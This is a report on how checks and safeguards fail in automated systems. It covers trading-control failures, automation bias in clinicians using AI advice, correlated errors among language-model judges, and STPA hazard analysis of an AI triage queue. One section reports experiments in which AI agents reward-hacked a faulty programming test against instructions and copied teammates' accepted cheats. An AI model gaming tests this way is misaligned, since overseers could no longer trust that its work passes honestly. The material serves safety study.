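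None of these accounts rules out the selling program as a cause, since a large seller does more harm in a market cut off from other buyers. The program followed its instructions, so it did not fail as a component in Leveson's sense, but the instructions were a poor choice. The company had previously used algorithms that considered price, and one of those would probably have slowed its selling as the market fell.

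### Why a block is stronger than a warning

At Citigroup, the hard blocks cancelled more than half of the mistaken basket by value, while the 646 soft warnings in the same pop-up stopped none of it. Unlike a block, a warning works only if someone reads it, believes it and acts in time, and people who see too many false warnings learn to dismiss them, as hospital staff do. Citigroup's design made this worse, because reading every message meant scrolling through about 40 screens, while overriding the warnings took one click.

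Blocks also stop legitimate orders, so firms have to set them well above normal business. Eleven days after the error, Citigroup set a $4 billion block on baskets for its London desk. This would have stopped the $444 billion order, but it would allow an order almost 70 times larger than the trader intended. A much lower limit could obstruct real trades, since the client's trade that morning was worth more than $1 billion. For orders below the limit, the bank still needs warnings that people will read, or approval from a second person.

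A block must also apply to the right quantity. Citigroup already had a $2 billion limit on each order within a basket, but a basket of 349 orders could comply with it and still total almost $700 billion.

A well-chosen limit can become too loose. Citigroup had a control that suspended trading in a share if its price moved by 5% after the order arrived. In March 2020 staff raised the threshold to 15% because Covid-19 had made prices unusually volatile, and nobody reviewed it for two years. On the day of the error, the control suspended only 8 of the 284 orders. Citigroup returned the threshold to 5% four days later.

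A kill switch, which cancels a firm's outstanding orders at once, is useful when the limits have failed, but someone has to decide to use it. The Citigroup trader stopped the selling within about three minutes of noticing the problem. Knight's engineers had no rule requiring them to disconnect first and look for the fault afterwards. Stopping also doesn't undo the trades a firm has already made. Knight still had to get rid of about $6.65 billion in unwanted positions, so an automatic limit in the first few seconds would have helped far more than a quick decision ten minutes later.

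### When many firms use similar models

Supervisors worry that AI could make firms behave more alike. In April 2025, the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee warned that firms using AI to trade might take similar positions and then react to a shock in the same way, which would amplify the shock. A weakness in a widely used model could also cause many lenders to misjudge the same credit risk. The committee was also concerned about dependence on a few outside suppliers, because if a popular model failed, many firms could be unable to provide services such as urgent payments.

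These are projections rather than findings from an accident. The observed evidence comes from older automation and supports part of the concern. In the flash crash, firms with separately built systems withdrew at the same time because they had similar reasons to be cautious. A single piece of shared information can also trigger a crash. INSEAD Knowledge mentions a brief one in 2013, after hackers used the Associated Press's Twitter account to report explosions at the White House. Buying models from different suppliers would therefore reduce the danger of a common defect but would not guarantee that firms behaved differently from one another in a crisis.

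Individual firms are badly placed to detect this risk. Citigroup tested its trading systems one at a time and did not test how an order passed between them. Testing how orders from different firms interact is harder still. A supervisor would need to know which firms use which models, and for what decisions. In October 2025 the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates the work of national financial authorities, reported that most authorities were still at an early stage of monitoring AI use and had gaps in their data.

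## Why does a second check so often miss the error?

Banks that buy AI models from different suppliers can still make the same mistake, and so can two checkers in one workflow. Organisations add a second check because they expect both checkers to miss the same error only rarely. How rarely depends on this product:

chance that both miss a case = the AI's miss rate × the person's miss rate on the cases the AI missed

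Radpour (2026), in *Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking*, uses this reasoning to defend imperfect AI models. The creators of a laboratory-safety benchmark had judged current models unsafe to deploy because none identified more than 70% of hazards. Radpour replies that such a model can still be useful as an extra check on a person. In one example, the person misses 20% of hazards and the AI misses 40%. If their misses are unrelated, the person also misses 20% of the hazards that the AI missed, so only 8% of all hazards get past both.

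The gain shrinks quickly if the person does worse on the cases where the AI is silent.

| Person's miss rate where the AI is silent | Hazards that both miss | Compared with the person alone (20%) |
|---|---|---|
| 20% (unrelated misses) | 8% | Much better |
| 35% | 14% | Somewhat better |
| 50% | 20% | No gain |
| 70% | 28% | Worse |

The break-even point is the person's usual miss rate divided by the AI's, here 20% ÷ 40% = 50%. With a more accurate AI, the person can be more complacent before the pair does worse than the person would alone. If the AI missed only 10% of hazards, the pair would miss at most 10%, even if the person caught none of those.

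All these figures hold only if people act on every correct flag. The AI in the example flags 60 of every 100 hazards, so if people dismiss one correct flag in ten, they miss another 6.

Radpour accepts that the gain depends on people acting on the AI's prompts, and says the danger is greatest when they defer to its errors. Radpour still argues that people's errors and the AI's stay largely unrelated as long as the AI only advises, but does not measure the overlap.

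### How much the errors overlap

In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) asked 46 dermatology physicians to answer 16 questions each, first alone and then after seeing an AI's answer with its cited sources. The physicians could keep or change their original answers. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%.

The published counts imply that the AI was wrong in 92 of the 736 decisions. The table shows how often the physician was wrong as well.

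| | Decisions where both were wrong |
|---|---|
| Expected if their errors were unrelated | 27 |
| Physicians' answers before they saw the AI's | 44 |
| Physicians' answers afterwards | 61 |

The rise from 27 to 44 occurs because some questions are hard for everyone. Working alone, the physicians were wrong on 48% of the questions the AI got wrong, compared with 27% of the rest. Complacency played no part in this rise, because the physicians had not yet seen the AI's answer. The further rise to 61 comes from 17 decisions in which a physician gave up a correct answer after seeing the AI's wrong one.

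Citations seem to explain most of those 17 cases. Physicians kept their own correct answer in only 8 of 23 cases when they thought at least one cited source supported the AI's wrong answer, compared with 23 of 25 when they thought none did. The numbers are small, and physicians who already doubted their own answer may have been more likely to see support in a source, so the citations may be only part of the cause.

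The assumption that people act on correct advice also failed. In 171 decisions, the AI was right and the physicians started with a wrong answer. They switched to the right answer in 110 of these and stayed wrong in 61. The physicians therefore lost more correct answers by ignoring good advice than by following bad advice.

### Following wrong advice

Automation bias includes overlooking what a machine does not flag as well as following what it recommends. Training people to be critical of AI does not eliminate this bias, according to *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a 2025 trial in Pakistan. The 44 doctors had completed 20 hours of training that covered how to evaluate an AI's output. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult or ignore recommendations from GPT-4o, a language model. For half of the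 doctors, the researchers had put errors into three of the six recommendations.

Doctors with the flawed recommendations scored 73.3% on diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the others. After adjustment, the gap was 14 points. Since half the cases had no planted error, the drop on the flawed ones was probably about twice as large. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that about 70% of the doctors in both groups chose to consult the AI.

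Every doctor in that trial had access to AI advice, so the result does not show whether flawed advice is worse than none. Another experiment suggests it can be. The review *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes a simulated diagnostic study of 223 health professionals in which wrong AI recommendations reduced accuracy to significantly below the level without AI.

Experienced reviewers miss fewer errors, but they still miss many. *Augmentation or erosion?*, another review, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. The researchers made the first ten suggestions correct to establish trust, then made 12 of the next 40 wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among the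 most experienced. The suggestions came from the researchers, not a working product, and a hospital would probably not keep using a tool that was wrong 30% of the time.

Evidence from ordinary clinics is more reassuring, though less direct. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* compared doctors' notes from real consultations with and without a chatbot's help. A classifier could barely distinguish the two sets of notes, which suggests that the doctors were not copying the chatbot's assessments wholesale. But the comparison does not show how often the chatbot was wrong, or whether the doctors noticed its errors.

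### Time pressure and volume

People are more likely to skip their own checks when they are busy. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) attributes this finding to a 2010 review by Parasuraman and Manzey, who studied automation in aviation, medicine and the military and explained the skipped checks by the limits of human attention. People also defer more when an answer is harder to verify, according to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*.

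*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) reports a pathology experiment on time pressure. Medical experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in tissue samples, first alone and then with an AI's estimate. The key threshold was 25%. In 67 of 560 assessments, the experts moved their estimate across it to agree with the AI. They were right to switch in 29 cases and wrong in 38, so wrong advice overturned a correct judgment in about 7% of assessments. The experiment found no change in that rate under time pressure, but time pressure made the resulting estimates less accurate. With only 38 wrong switches to compare, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate change in the rate.

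As with the hospital alerts, volume alone can make a check fail, even if the reviewer is never complacent. If a reviewer has six hours to approve 200 AI outputs and a proper check takes ten minutes, they can properly check only 36. The record may still list a human approval for all 200.

### Relying on the other checkers

A person may also check less carefully because someone else will look at the case, or already has. Three independent checks that each miss 20% of errors would let through 0.8%. If each checker relaxes because of the other two and misses 60%, the three let through 21.6%, slightly more than one careful person would miss.

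Those miss rates are invented, and the best evidence for the pattern comes from incidents, not experiments. The 39-pill dose at UCSF got past a doctor, a pharmacist and a barcode scan. A fourth approver would not have helped much if that person had also trusted the earlier approvals.

### Loss of skill

Someone who uses an AI for months may also become worse at the task without it. They would then miss more errors in the cases the AI doesn't flag.

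The best-known evidence is a 2025 study of colonoscopy in Poland, where doctors had begun using an AI that highlights possible growths on the video during the examination. The researchers looked only at colonoscopies done without the AI, before and after the clinics introduced it. The share in which doctors found an adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. *Augmentation or erosion?* says the study covered 1,443 procedures by 19 doctors. The study was observational, so a change in the patients or the workload could explain some of the fall.

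Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) tested the same concern in Norway in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* and found no loss of skill. Thirteen doctors performed 5,013 colonoscopies in three phases: before they had the AI, while they used it, and after the researchers took it away. The table shows the share of colonoscopies in which they found a polyp of at least 5 mm.

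| Doctors | Before the AI | With the AI | After its removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less experienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The less experienced doctors did better with the AI, and neither group did significantly worse after losing it than before having it. For the experienced doctors, the 95% confidence interval runs from 24% lower odds of finding a polyp to 12% higher. In Poland the odds fell by about 27%, so a drop that large seems unlikely in Norway, but a smaller one is possible. The less experienced doctors were also gaining practice throughout the study, which could hide some loss of skill. Three of them did 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last phase.

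The two studies also measured different things. The Polish doctors were working without the AI at clinics that still used it, while the Norwegian doctors no longer had it at all and may have returned to their old habits. Loss of skill is therefore a plausible reason for checks to get worse over time, but the evidence for it is much weaker than the evidence that people follow wrong advice.

### When one AI checks another

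An AI reviewer doesn't get tired or lose its skills, so companies increasingly use one model to check another's work. This helps only if the two models make different mistakes.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared more than 350 language models and found that they often make the same errors. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% for random guessing among the wrong answers. Errors were more similar between models from the same company, and also between more accurate models, even from different companies. Buying the best model from each of two suppliers may therefore provide less diversity than it seems to.

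Kim and colleagues also studied models as judges of other models' answers. A judge that would have given the same wrong answer marks it as correct. The judges therefore overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially models from the same company as the judge.

Adding more judges does little to catch the errors that a second check misses. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) gave nine models from seven families 1,000 pairs of sentences and asked whether the first sentence implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. The correct answer was the one most of 100 people had chosen. All nine models were wrong on 51 pairs, whereas independent judges with the same error rates would all be wrong on fewer than one.

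Kohli converts the overlap into a number of independent votes:

effective votes = k ÷ [1 + (k − 1) × φ]

Here k is the number of judges and φ is the average correlation between two judges' errors, which is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if they are identical. With nine judges and a correlation of 0.391, the panel has about 2.2 effective votes. Even an unlimited number of similar judges would have only 1 ÷ 0.391, or about 2.6 effective votes. The panel's majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for its best single member.

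Some of these sentence pairs are ambiguous, so an answer that counts as wrong may be a defensible reading. Mathematics has clearer answers, and the models' errors overlap there too. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, tested 67 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, and found that all of them failed the same 17 of 330 problems (5.2%). That is about two and a half times the number expected from the correlations between pairs of models. No method of choosing among the models' answers could have scored above 94.8%. Seventeen is a small number, however, and a mistake in the official answers would look like an error that all the models shared.

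### Agents that copy a cheat

Two models can also fail together because one sees what the other did. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments on this with about 20,000 AI agents. Each agent received a programming problem with several tests, one of which was faulty and rejected correct code. The instructions told agents not to tailor their code to the tests and to report any task they could not complete. An agent could cheat by writing code that returned the answer the faulty test expected.

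Vaid found that 7% of agents cheated when working alone. Vaid then put agents in teams with a shared record of their teammates' code, which an automatic check labelled "accepted" if it passed the tests. Of the agents who saw an accepted cheat in the record, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. By approving one cheat, the faulty check made others much more likely.

A better check only partly solved the problem. In one experiment, an AI reviewer read each submission and rejected 171 of 172 cheats. The rejected code stayed in the record, though, and 59 of the 172 agents who saw it (34%) cheated anyway. This looks like a workflow failure, because the reviewer caught almost every cheat. Hiding rejected code from the other agents might have prevented much of the copying, but Vaid did not test this.

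Vaid offers two explanations for the copying, and both are probably true. The first is that agents treat an "accepted" label as permission. Among lone agents who had no cheat to copy but read a sentence saying that code passing the visible tests is accepted, 30 of 68 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 team members who had an empty record and didn't read that sentence. The second is that the record gives agents a working method, which would explain why they copied even rejected cheats.

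When an honest agent warned the team about the faulty test, 20% of agents cheated if the cheat had no label, but 82% cheated if the check had already accepted it. Adding a line to the record saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance reduced cheating from 96% to 68%.

These rates come from too narrow a set of experiments to apply to AI teams in general. About four-fifths of the agents ran on a single OpenAI model, every task was a programming problem with one faulty test, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments. Claude Opus 5.5, by contrast, reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. Cheating spread through networks of 256 agents on one problem, but none of the 3,055 agents cheated on the next problem.

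### Which remedies help?

A common suggestion is to have people record their own judgment before they see the AI's. *From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025) compared the two orders in a randomised trial with 70 US doctors. Doctors who saw the AI's opinion first scored 85% on diagnostic cases, and those who worked alone before consulting it scored 82%, a difference that was not statistically significant. Both groups beat the 75% that doctors scored with conventional resources. The doctors who saw the AI's opinion first did significantly better on final diagnoses and next steps.

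That result doesn't rule out that judging first helps when the AI is wrong, because the AI was usually right in this trial (its own answers scored 87%) and the researchers did not analyse its errors separately. But judging first is not a complete protection. The physicians in Chanda and colleagues' experiment all recorded an answer before seeing the AI's, and they still gave up 17 of the 48 correct answers that the AI disagreed with.

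Everett and colleagues also noticed the reverse problem. Doctors who judged the case before consulting the AI pasted their answers into it along with the case. The AI was instructed to analyse the case independently before considering those answers, but apparently didn't. In a sample of 58 cases, its list contained all three of the doctor's diagnoses 48% of the time when it had seen them and 3% of the time when it had not. A hospital that wants an independent second opinion should therefore send the AI the case without the doctor's answer.

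The results for explanations are mixed. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) randomly assigned 101 radiologists to diagnose 20 cases either without an AI or with one of three kinds of AI advice. Advice with step-by-step reasoning raised accuracy by 12.2 percentage points over no AI, while a diagnosis with little or no explanation raised it by 5 points, which was not statistically significant.

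Some of that advantage came from better advice, because the AI was right in 80% of cases when it reasoned step by step and in 75% when it did not. The researchers still found a benefit after adjusting for whether the AI was right. They found no significant benefit when they looked only at cases where all three kinds of advice were equally right or wrong, but this excluded many cases where the advice could have made a difference.

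Other explanations have failed to protect people from bad advice. *Local Deployment of Open-Weight Language Models in Dermatology* describes an experiment by Jabbour and colleagues in which systematically biased AI predictions reduced clinicians' diagnostic accuracy by 11.3%. *AI Consilium* (2026) reports that visual explanations of the predictions did not remove the harm. An explanation probably helps when it contains a step the reader can check against the case, and probably does harm when it only makes the answer look better supported.

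There is little evidence that showing the AI's uncertainty helps. One way to show it is to list several possible diagnoses in order of likelihood, but in Spitzer and colleagues' experiment, radiologists who saw such a list followed a wrong first suggestion 63–80% of the time, compared with 25–31% for those who saw a single diagnosis. A confidence score might work better, but only if the score is lower when the AI is wrong. It also can't help with a missed case if the software displays scores only for the cases it flags.

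People and AI sometimes work very well together. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a trial in which pathologists made 5,264 assessments with an AI's help. Only 32 assessments (0.6%) became less accurate after the AI's help, and improvements were more common. The AI was wrong in only 120 assessments, and in 12 of these pathologists replaced a correct answer with its error. The AI's accuracy therefore limited the damage, as the formula predicts.

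Adding a human check can make results worse when the AI outperforms people, according to research described in Medical Economics. The publication also cites a 2025 review of 52 clinical studies, which found that teams of doctors and AI did no better than the AI alone. One likely reason is that people, especially experts, tend to override advice even after learning that it is more accurate than they are.

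So a general instruction to be more sceptical is risky. In Chanda and colleagues' experiment, a warning that prevented half of the 17 harmful switches would have saved eight or nine correct answers. But if it had also led physicians to reject more than nine of the 110 good suggestions they accepted, they would have made more errors overall.

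## How can these hazards be found on paper before deployment?

STPA (System-Theoretic Process Analysis) is the STAMP method for finding hazards in advance. It uses the same kind of diagram as CAST, but the analyst starts from a design and works out how each controller could contribute to an accident, including the people whose second check everyone else relies on. The *STPA Handbook*, by Leveson and Thomas (2018), sets out four steps:

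1. Define the losses to prevent and the hazards that could lead to them.
2. Draw the control structure.
3. List the unsafe control actions.
4. Build loss scenarios that explain how each hazard could arise.

The following example, including its numbers, is invented to show how the steps work. A hospital buys an AI that examines head scans for bleeding in the brain. Its radiologists read scans in order of arrival, except for those the ward marks as emergencies, which go straight to a radiologist. The AI is meant to catch bleeds that nobody suspected. When it detects one, it flags the scan, and the queue software moves that scan to the front. The purchase looks safe because a radiologist still reads every scan, and the worst outcome seems to be that the AI misses a bleed and the scan keeps its original place in the queue.

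### Losses and hazards

The loss to prevent is that a patient dies or suffers lasting injury because treatment came too late. Two hazards could lead to it:

- A scan that shows an urgent condition waits unread for more than four hours.
- A radiologist has found an urgent condition, but the staff treating the patient do not know.

The list omits "the AI misses a bleed" because that is only one possible cause of a long wait. A team that listed it as the hazard would focus on the model and could overlook the other causes. Leveson and Thomas also advise against using the word "unsafe" when describing a hazard, because it lets a team avoid deciding what would be unsafe. Here the team had to choose a number, and it chose four hours because that is the usual wait without the AI, though the hospital's doctors might insist on less.

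The team then turns each hazard into a constraint by reversing it. For example, no scan that shows an urgent condition may wait unread for more than four hours. Since nobody knows what an unread scan shows, this limit has to apply to every scan in the queue. If a scan does pass four hours, a second constraint requires someone to notice and get it read. Neither constraint mentions a solution, such as a more accurate AI, because choosing one this early could rule out better ones.

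### The control structure

Leveson and Thomas put the controllers with the most authority at the top of the diagram. Downward arrows are actions, and upward arrows are feedback. In the example, the department manager is at the top, with the radiologist and the AI below, then the ward, and the patient at the bottom. The radiologist does not command the ward, so reports and phone calls between them are drawn as sideways arrows.

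| Controller | Actions | Information received |
|---|---|---|
| Department manager | Sets staffing, the AI's threshold and the rules of the queue | A monthly report of average waiting times |
| AI | Flags a scan, which moves it to the front | The scan, but not what the radiologist later finds |
| Radiologist | Reads the next scan, writes a report, phones the ward about a bleed | The images, the flags and the length of the queue |
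| Ward | Orders scans, marks emergencies, treats the patient | The patient's condition, the report and whether a scan has a flag |

An arrow in the diagram means that a message can be sent, but doesn't guarantee that anyone will send it, believe it or obey it. Drawing the diagram can still expose gaps before the analysis begins. In this diagram, no controller is responsible for watching the oldest scan in the queue, and the manager, who could add staff, receives only averages.

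### Unsafe control actions

A controller can make an action unsafe in four ways. It can withhold an action that is needed, give one that does harm, give it at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or, if the action takes time, stop it too soon or continue it too long. Leveson and Thomas call this list provably complete. A team can still overlook some of the circumstances in which an action becomes unsafe, so the table below is only a start.

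| Action | Withheld | Given | Mistimed | Wrong duration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI flags a scan | The scan shows a bleed | The scan is normal and urgent scans are waiting | The scan shows a bleed and has already waited an hour | Does not apply |
| Radiologist phones the ward | The scan shows a bleed | The call is about the wrong patient | The ward has already given a drug that worsens bleeding | The call ends before the ward has understood |
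| Ward gives a blood thinner | The patient has a clot and the report rules out a bleed | The patient's unread scan shows a bleed | A patient with a clot gets it hours after the report rules out a bleed | The drug continues after the report of a bleed |
| Manager adds a second radiologist | A scan is about to pass four hours | The radiologist leaves a more urgent queue | A scan has already passed four hours | The radiologist leaves while old scans remain |

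Each entry needs a controller, an action, one of the four types, the circumstances and a link to a hazard. The circumstances must be the actual conditions, not what the controller believes them to be. For example, "The ward gives a blood thinner when the unread scan shows a bleed" is a proper entry. "The ward gives a blood thinner when it believes there is no bleed" is not, because the belief explains why the ward acted, and explanations belong in the next step.

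Leveson and Thomas keep an entry even when a safeguard exists, since the safeguard may not work when it is needed. Engineers often want to delete such entries. In this case, they might say that a missing flag cannot hurt anyone because a radiologist reads every scan anyway. But the AI has changed how long that safeguard takes, which is another reason to keep the entry.

### Why a missed bleed waits longer

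Suppose a scan joins the queue with 40 others ahead of it, and the radiologists read 10 an hour. In order of arrival, it waits 40 ÷ 10 = 4 hours. Now suppose the AI flags 4 new scans an hour, and all of them go first. Only 6 readings an hour remain for the older scans, so an unflagged scan waits 40 ÷ 6, or about 6.7 hours. In general:

wait for an unflagged scan = scans ahead of it ÷ (scans read per hour − newly flagged scans per hour)

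If the AI has missed a bleed in that scan, a radiologist will see it about 2 hours 40 minutes later than before the hospital bought the AI. The wait also rises faster and faster as the AI flags more scans, reaching 10 hours at 6 flagged scans an hour and 20 hours at 8.

Four flags an hour is a lot for one AI. In *A Quantitative Framework to Predict Wait-Time Impacts Due to AI-Triage Devices*, Mastrianni, Deshpande and colleagues (2025) averaged the accuracy of 12 AIs that US regulators had cleared for detecting brain bleeds. On average, the AIs caught about 94% of bleeds and wrongly flagged about 7% of other scans. If 10 scans arrived an hour and one showed a bleed, an AI with this accuracy would flag about 1.5 an hour, and the unflagged scan would wait 4.7 hours. A department that uses several AIs on the same queue will get more flags.

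The AI has the same effect in a department that keeps up with its work. Suppose scans arrive at random, averaging 8 an hour, and reading times also vary at random, averaging six minutes. The queueing formulas that Mastrianni and colleagues use give an average wait of 24 minutes if scans are read in order of arrival. If the AI flags half of the scans to be read first, those wait an average of 8 minutes and the others 40. The average over all patients is still 24, because changing the order does not let anyone read faster. As in the first calculation, unflagged scans wait 1.67 times as long as they would in order of arrival. This ratio is 1 ÷ (1 − 0.4), where 0.4 is the share of reading capacity that flagged scans use.

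Moving AI-flagged scans ahead in the queue is usually worthwhile for the patients the AI is meant to help. In the simplest simulation by Mastrianni and colleagues at the US Food and Drug Administration, each patient with the target condition gained more time on average than a patient with another urgent condition lost. But when the AI flagged scans very freely, the gain shrank and the other patients' delay grew to about 50 minutes. A patient can also be at risk even if the AI makes no error on their scan. If the AI looks only for bleeds, a scan showing another emergency goes behind every flagged scan, including the false alarms.

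### Loss scenarios

The last step is to explain how an unsafe action could come about, or how a safe one could have no effect. Thomas, Klein and Holthaus (2026), in *STPA Hazard Analysis Practice*, sort the explanations by where the control loop breaks:

- **Controller:** it received correct information and still acted unsafely.
- **Feedback path:** its information did not show the true state of the process.
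- **Control path:** it acted safely, but the action never arrived.
- **Controlled process:** the action arrived, but the process did not respond as intended.

According to Leveson and Thomas, the most common mistake in writing scenarios is to list isolated factors, such as "sensor failure", without saying how they lead to harm. *STPA for Software Systems* (Klein, Holthaus and Barroso, 2025) gives a proper scenario from Google. An engineer does not undo a faulty software release even though the service is returning errors, because two teams share the duty of responding and the engineer wrongly believes the other team is on duty. The scan queue provides a scenario for each part of the loop.

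In the first case, the ward is the controller. A patient with a clot in the leg has had a head scan, and the AI missed a small bleed on it. The ward's screen correctly shows that the scan is unread and has no flag. For months, every bleed the ward has heard about was flagged within minutes, so the doctor takes the missing flag as good news and gives a blood thinner, which makes the bleeding worse.

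A break in the feedback path could mislead the manager. For example, an unflagged scan with a bleed has been waiting for five hours, and a second radiologist is available. The manager does not call anyone in, because the monthly report shows that the average wait for scans with a bleed has fallen since the AI arrived. The average is correct, but the few long waits barely affect it because the AI catches most bleeds.

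At night, the hospital sends its scans to an outside company, and the control path runs through that company's software. The AI correctly flags a bleed at 2 a.m., but the transfer copies the scan without the flag, so the scan joins the company's queue in order of arrival. The hospital's system records the flag as successful, much as the VA's software did with lost orders.

The process can also fail to respond to a correct and timely message. For example, a radiologist reads a flagged scan within ten minutes and phones the ward, but the patient moved to another ward an hour ago. The nurse who answers writes the message down to pass it on, but is then called to an emergency. A large trial suggests that a lot can depend on these later steps. *AI-based chest X-ray prioritization in the lung cancer diagnostic pathway* reports that the median time from X-ray to follow-up CT scan was 53 days whether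 or not the AI moved suspicious X-rays up the queue.

The team then writes a requirement for each scenario, and one for the missed bleed that sinks down the queue.

| Scenario | Requirement |
|---|---|
| The ward takes a missing flag as good news | The prescribing software must require a radiologist's report before anyone gives a blood thinner to a patient with an unread head scan |
| The manager sees only averages | The queue software must display the age of the oldest unread scan and alert the manager when it reaches three hours |
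| The night transfer drops the flag | The receiving system must confirm that each flagged scan has moved, and the hospital's system must alert the duty radiologist if no confirmation arrives within five minutes |
| The message stops at the old ward | The radiologist must speak to a doctor who is currently treating the patient |
| A missed bleed sinks down the queue | The queue software must move an unflagged scan to the front in time for a radiologist to read it within four hours |

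Klein and colleagues rank possible repairs by effort and impact, so that engineers can start with those that achieve a lot for little work. Displaying the age of the oldest scan is probably one such repair.

### A remedy that leaves the model alone

The maximum wait changes only the rule for sorting the queue, so the AI still flags the same scans and misses the same bleeds. Baltruschat, Steinmeister and colleagues (2020) tested such a rule in *Smart chest X-ray worklist prioritization using artificial intelligence*. They simulated about a million chest X-rays, using the timing of X-rays and reports from a hospital in Hamburg. The table shows how long patients with a collapsed lung, the most urgent finding, waited for a report.

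| How the software ordered the X-rays | Average wait (minutes) | Longest wait (minutes) |
|---|---|---|
| Order of arrival | 80.1 | 890 |
| AI that misses 18% of collapsed lungs | 35.6 | 1,178 |
| Same AI, set to miss only 5% | 36.7 | 1,293 |
| AI that misses 18%, with a maximum wait | 38.5 | 979 |
| A perfect AI | 30.3 | 320 |

The AI more than halved the average wait but lengthened the longest one by almost five hours. Setting it to miss fewer cases made the longest wait even longer, probably because the extra false alarms went ahead of the cases it still missed. Enforcing a maximum wait removed about two-thirds of the increase in the longest wait and added only three minutes to the average. By the test for a workflow harm, the very long waits therefore came mainly from the sorting rule. A perfect AI would also have prevented them, but none is available. The longest wait in a simulation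 is a single extreme case, so the direction of the changes matters more than the exact figures.

The rule doesn't give radiologists any more time to read, though. In the constructed example, they read 40 scans in four hours, so the 40 older scans would take up all four hours. Another 16 flagged scans arrive in that time. The department would have to read 14 scans an hour to finish all 56 within four hours, so the manager needs a warning before the limit and someone to call. Without extra staff, the hospital must accept a longer limit or let some flagged scans wait. Baltruschat and colleagues' simulated queue emptied once a day, which helps explain why the rule had so little downside there.

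### Who has to be in the room

No single person at the hospital would know enough to write all of these scenarios. A ward doctor knows how staff interpret a missing flag, and a technician knows what happens to scans at night. Leveson and Thomas recommend a small team whose members know different parts of the system, led by a facilitator who knows the method. They warn that designers can become defensive and argue that a listed error is impossible. Testers are useful on the team because they are used to doubting specifications.

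For the scan queue, the team would need a radiologist who works nights, a nurse or doctor from the ward, the technician who takes the scans, whoever maintains the queue software, an engineer from the AI's supplier, and the manager. The whole group does not have to meet often. Leveson and Thomas describe a factory project in which a team of eight met only twice, for less than three hours each time. The facilitator did the rest in individual or small meetings over three weeks, and the whole analysis took about 300 person-hours. Private meetings also help because a nurse may not want to describe a shortcut in front of a manager.

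The team needs to know about shortcuts because the analysis depends on an accurate picture of the work. Under the hospital's procedure, wards mark emergencies and radiologists read everything else in order. Baltruschat and colleagues note that doctors' urgency labels are often incomplete or ambiguous, with terms such as "ASAP" and "STAT". If wards label half of their scans that way, radiologists must already be choosing among them by some method that isn't in the procedure.

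The best way to find out how radiologists choose their next scan is to sit beside one and ask about each choice. The questions that Klein and colleagues asked software engineers are easy to adapt: Who decides which scan comes next? What do you look at when you decide? Does anyone ever tell you to read one out of turn? The analyst should also watch what the radiologist does when the AI flags a scan while they are reading another. In one of Mastrianni and colleagues' simulations, the AI saved about a quarter more time if the radiologist switched to the flagged scan immediately instead of finishing the current one.

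One visit is not enough, because the work differs by time of day. Thompson, Fergus and colleagues (2025), in *Impact of AI-Triage on Radiologist Report Turnaround Time*, studied an AI that flags blood clots in the lungs. After the hospital introduced it, the average time to a report for patients with a clot fell from 69 minutes to 47 during working hours. On nights, weekends and holidays, when fewer scans arrived, the average fell by only three minutes, which was not statistically significant.

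Computer records can cover more shifts than an observer, but someone who knows the work has to interpret them. Thompson and colleagues had to discard 5,327 of 16,579 examinations because the scan's recorded finish time was later than its report's. Staff had typed in the finish time by hand, while the computer had logged the report time. The system also recorded when a radiologist closed a scan but not when they opened it, so the researchers estimated reading times from the gaps between closures. They did this only for trainee doctors, because senior radiologists often did other work in between. The records also did not include how many radiologists were available, so the researchers asked the radiologists.

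### Adapting the method to AI

Engineers developed STPA for systems such as aircraft, whose designers largely agree on what counts as an accident. In *From Silos to Systems*, Rismani, Dobbe and Moon (2024) tried it on three AI systems: a sepsis alert for premature infants, an automatic insulin pump, and image generators that artists use for storyboards. They kept STPA's four steps and turned their adjustments into a guideline called PHASE (Process-oriented Hazard Analysis for AI Systems).

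The analysis widens the definition of a loss to include social harms and poor performance. For the sepsis alert, the losses include the infant's life, the patient's privacy and a doctor's reputation. The analysis covers how people collect data, build the model and use it, because developers can control those processes but have little direct control over what a model learns.

The AI's role in the control structure can change with how people use it. The sepsis alert is officially an aid to doctors, who make the decisions. If the hospital requires doctors to follow it, the alert in effect controls them, and the diagram should show that. Similarly, the hospital may describe its scan queue AI as a support tool, but if a radiologist always opens the next scan on the list, the AI's ordering determines what they read.

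Rismani and colleagues group the unsafe actions they found into malfunctions, poor design choices or misuse, and failures of communication. For example, a data team might choose the wrong clinical measurements for the sepsis model, or a developer might receive incomplete safety requirements. Their main addition to the last step is a type of scenario in which the AI changes after deployment, through retraining, an update or wider use, and the safeguards are not adjusted to match.

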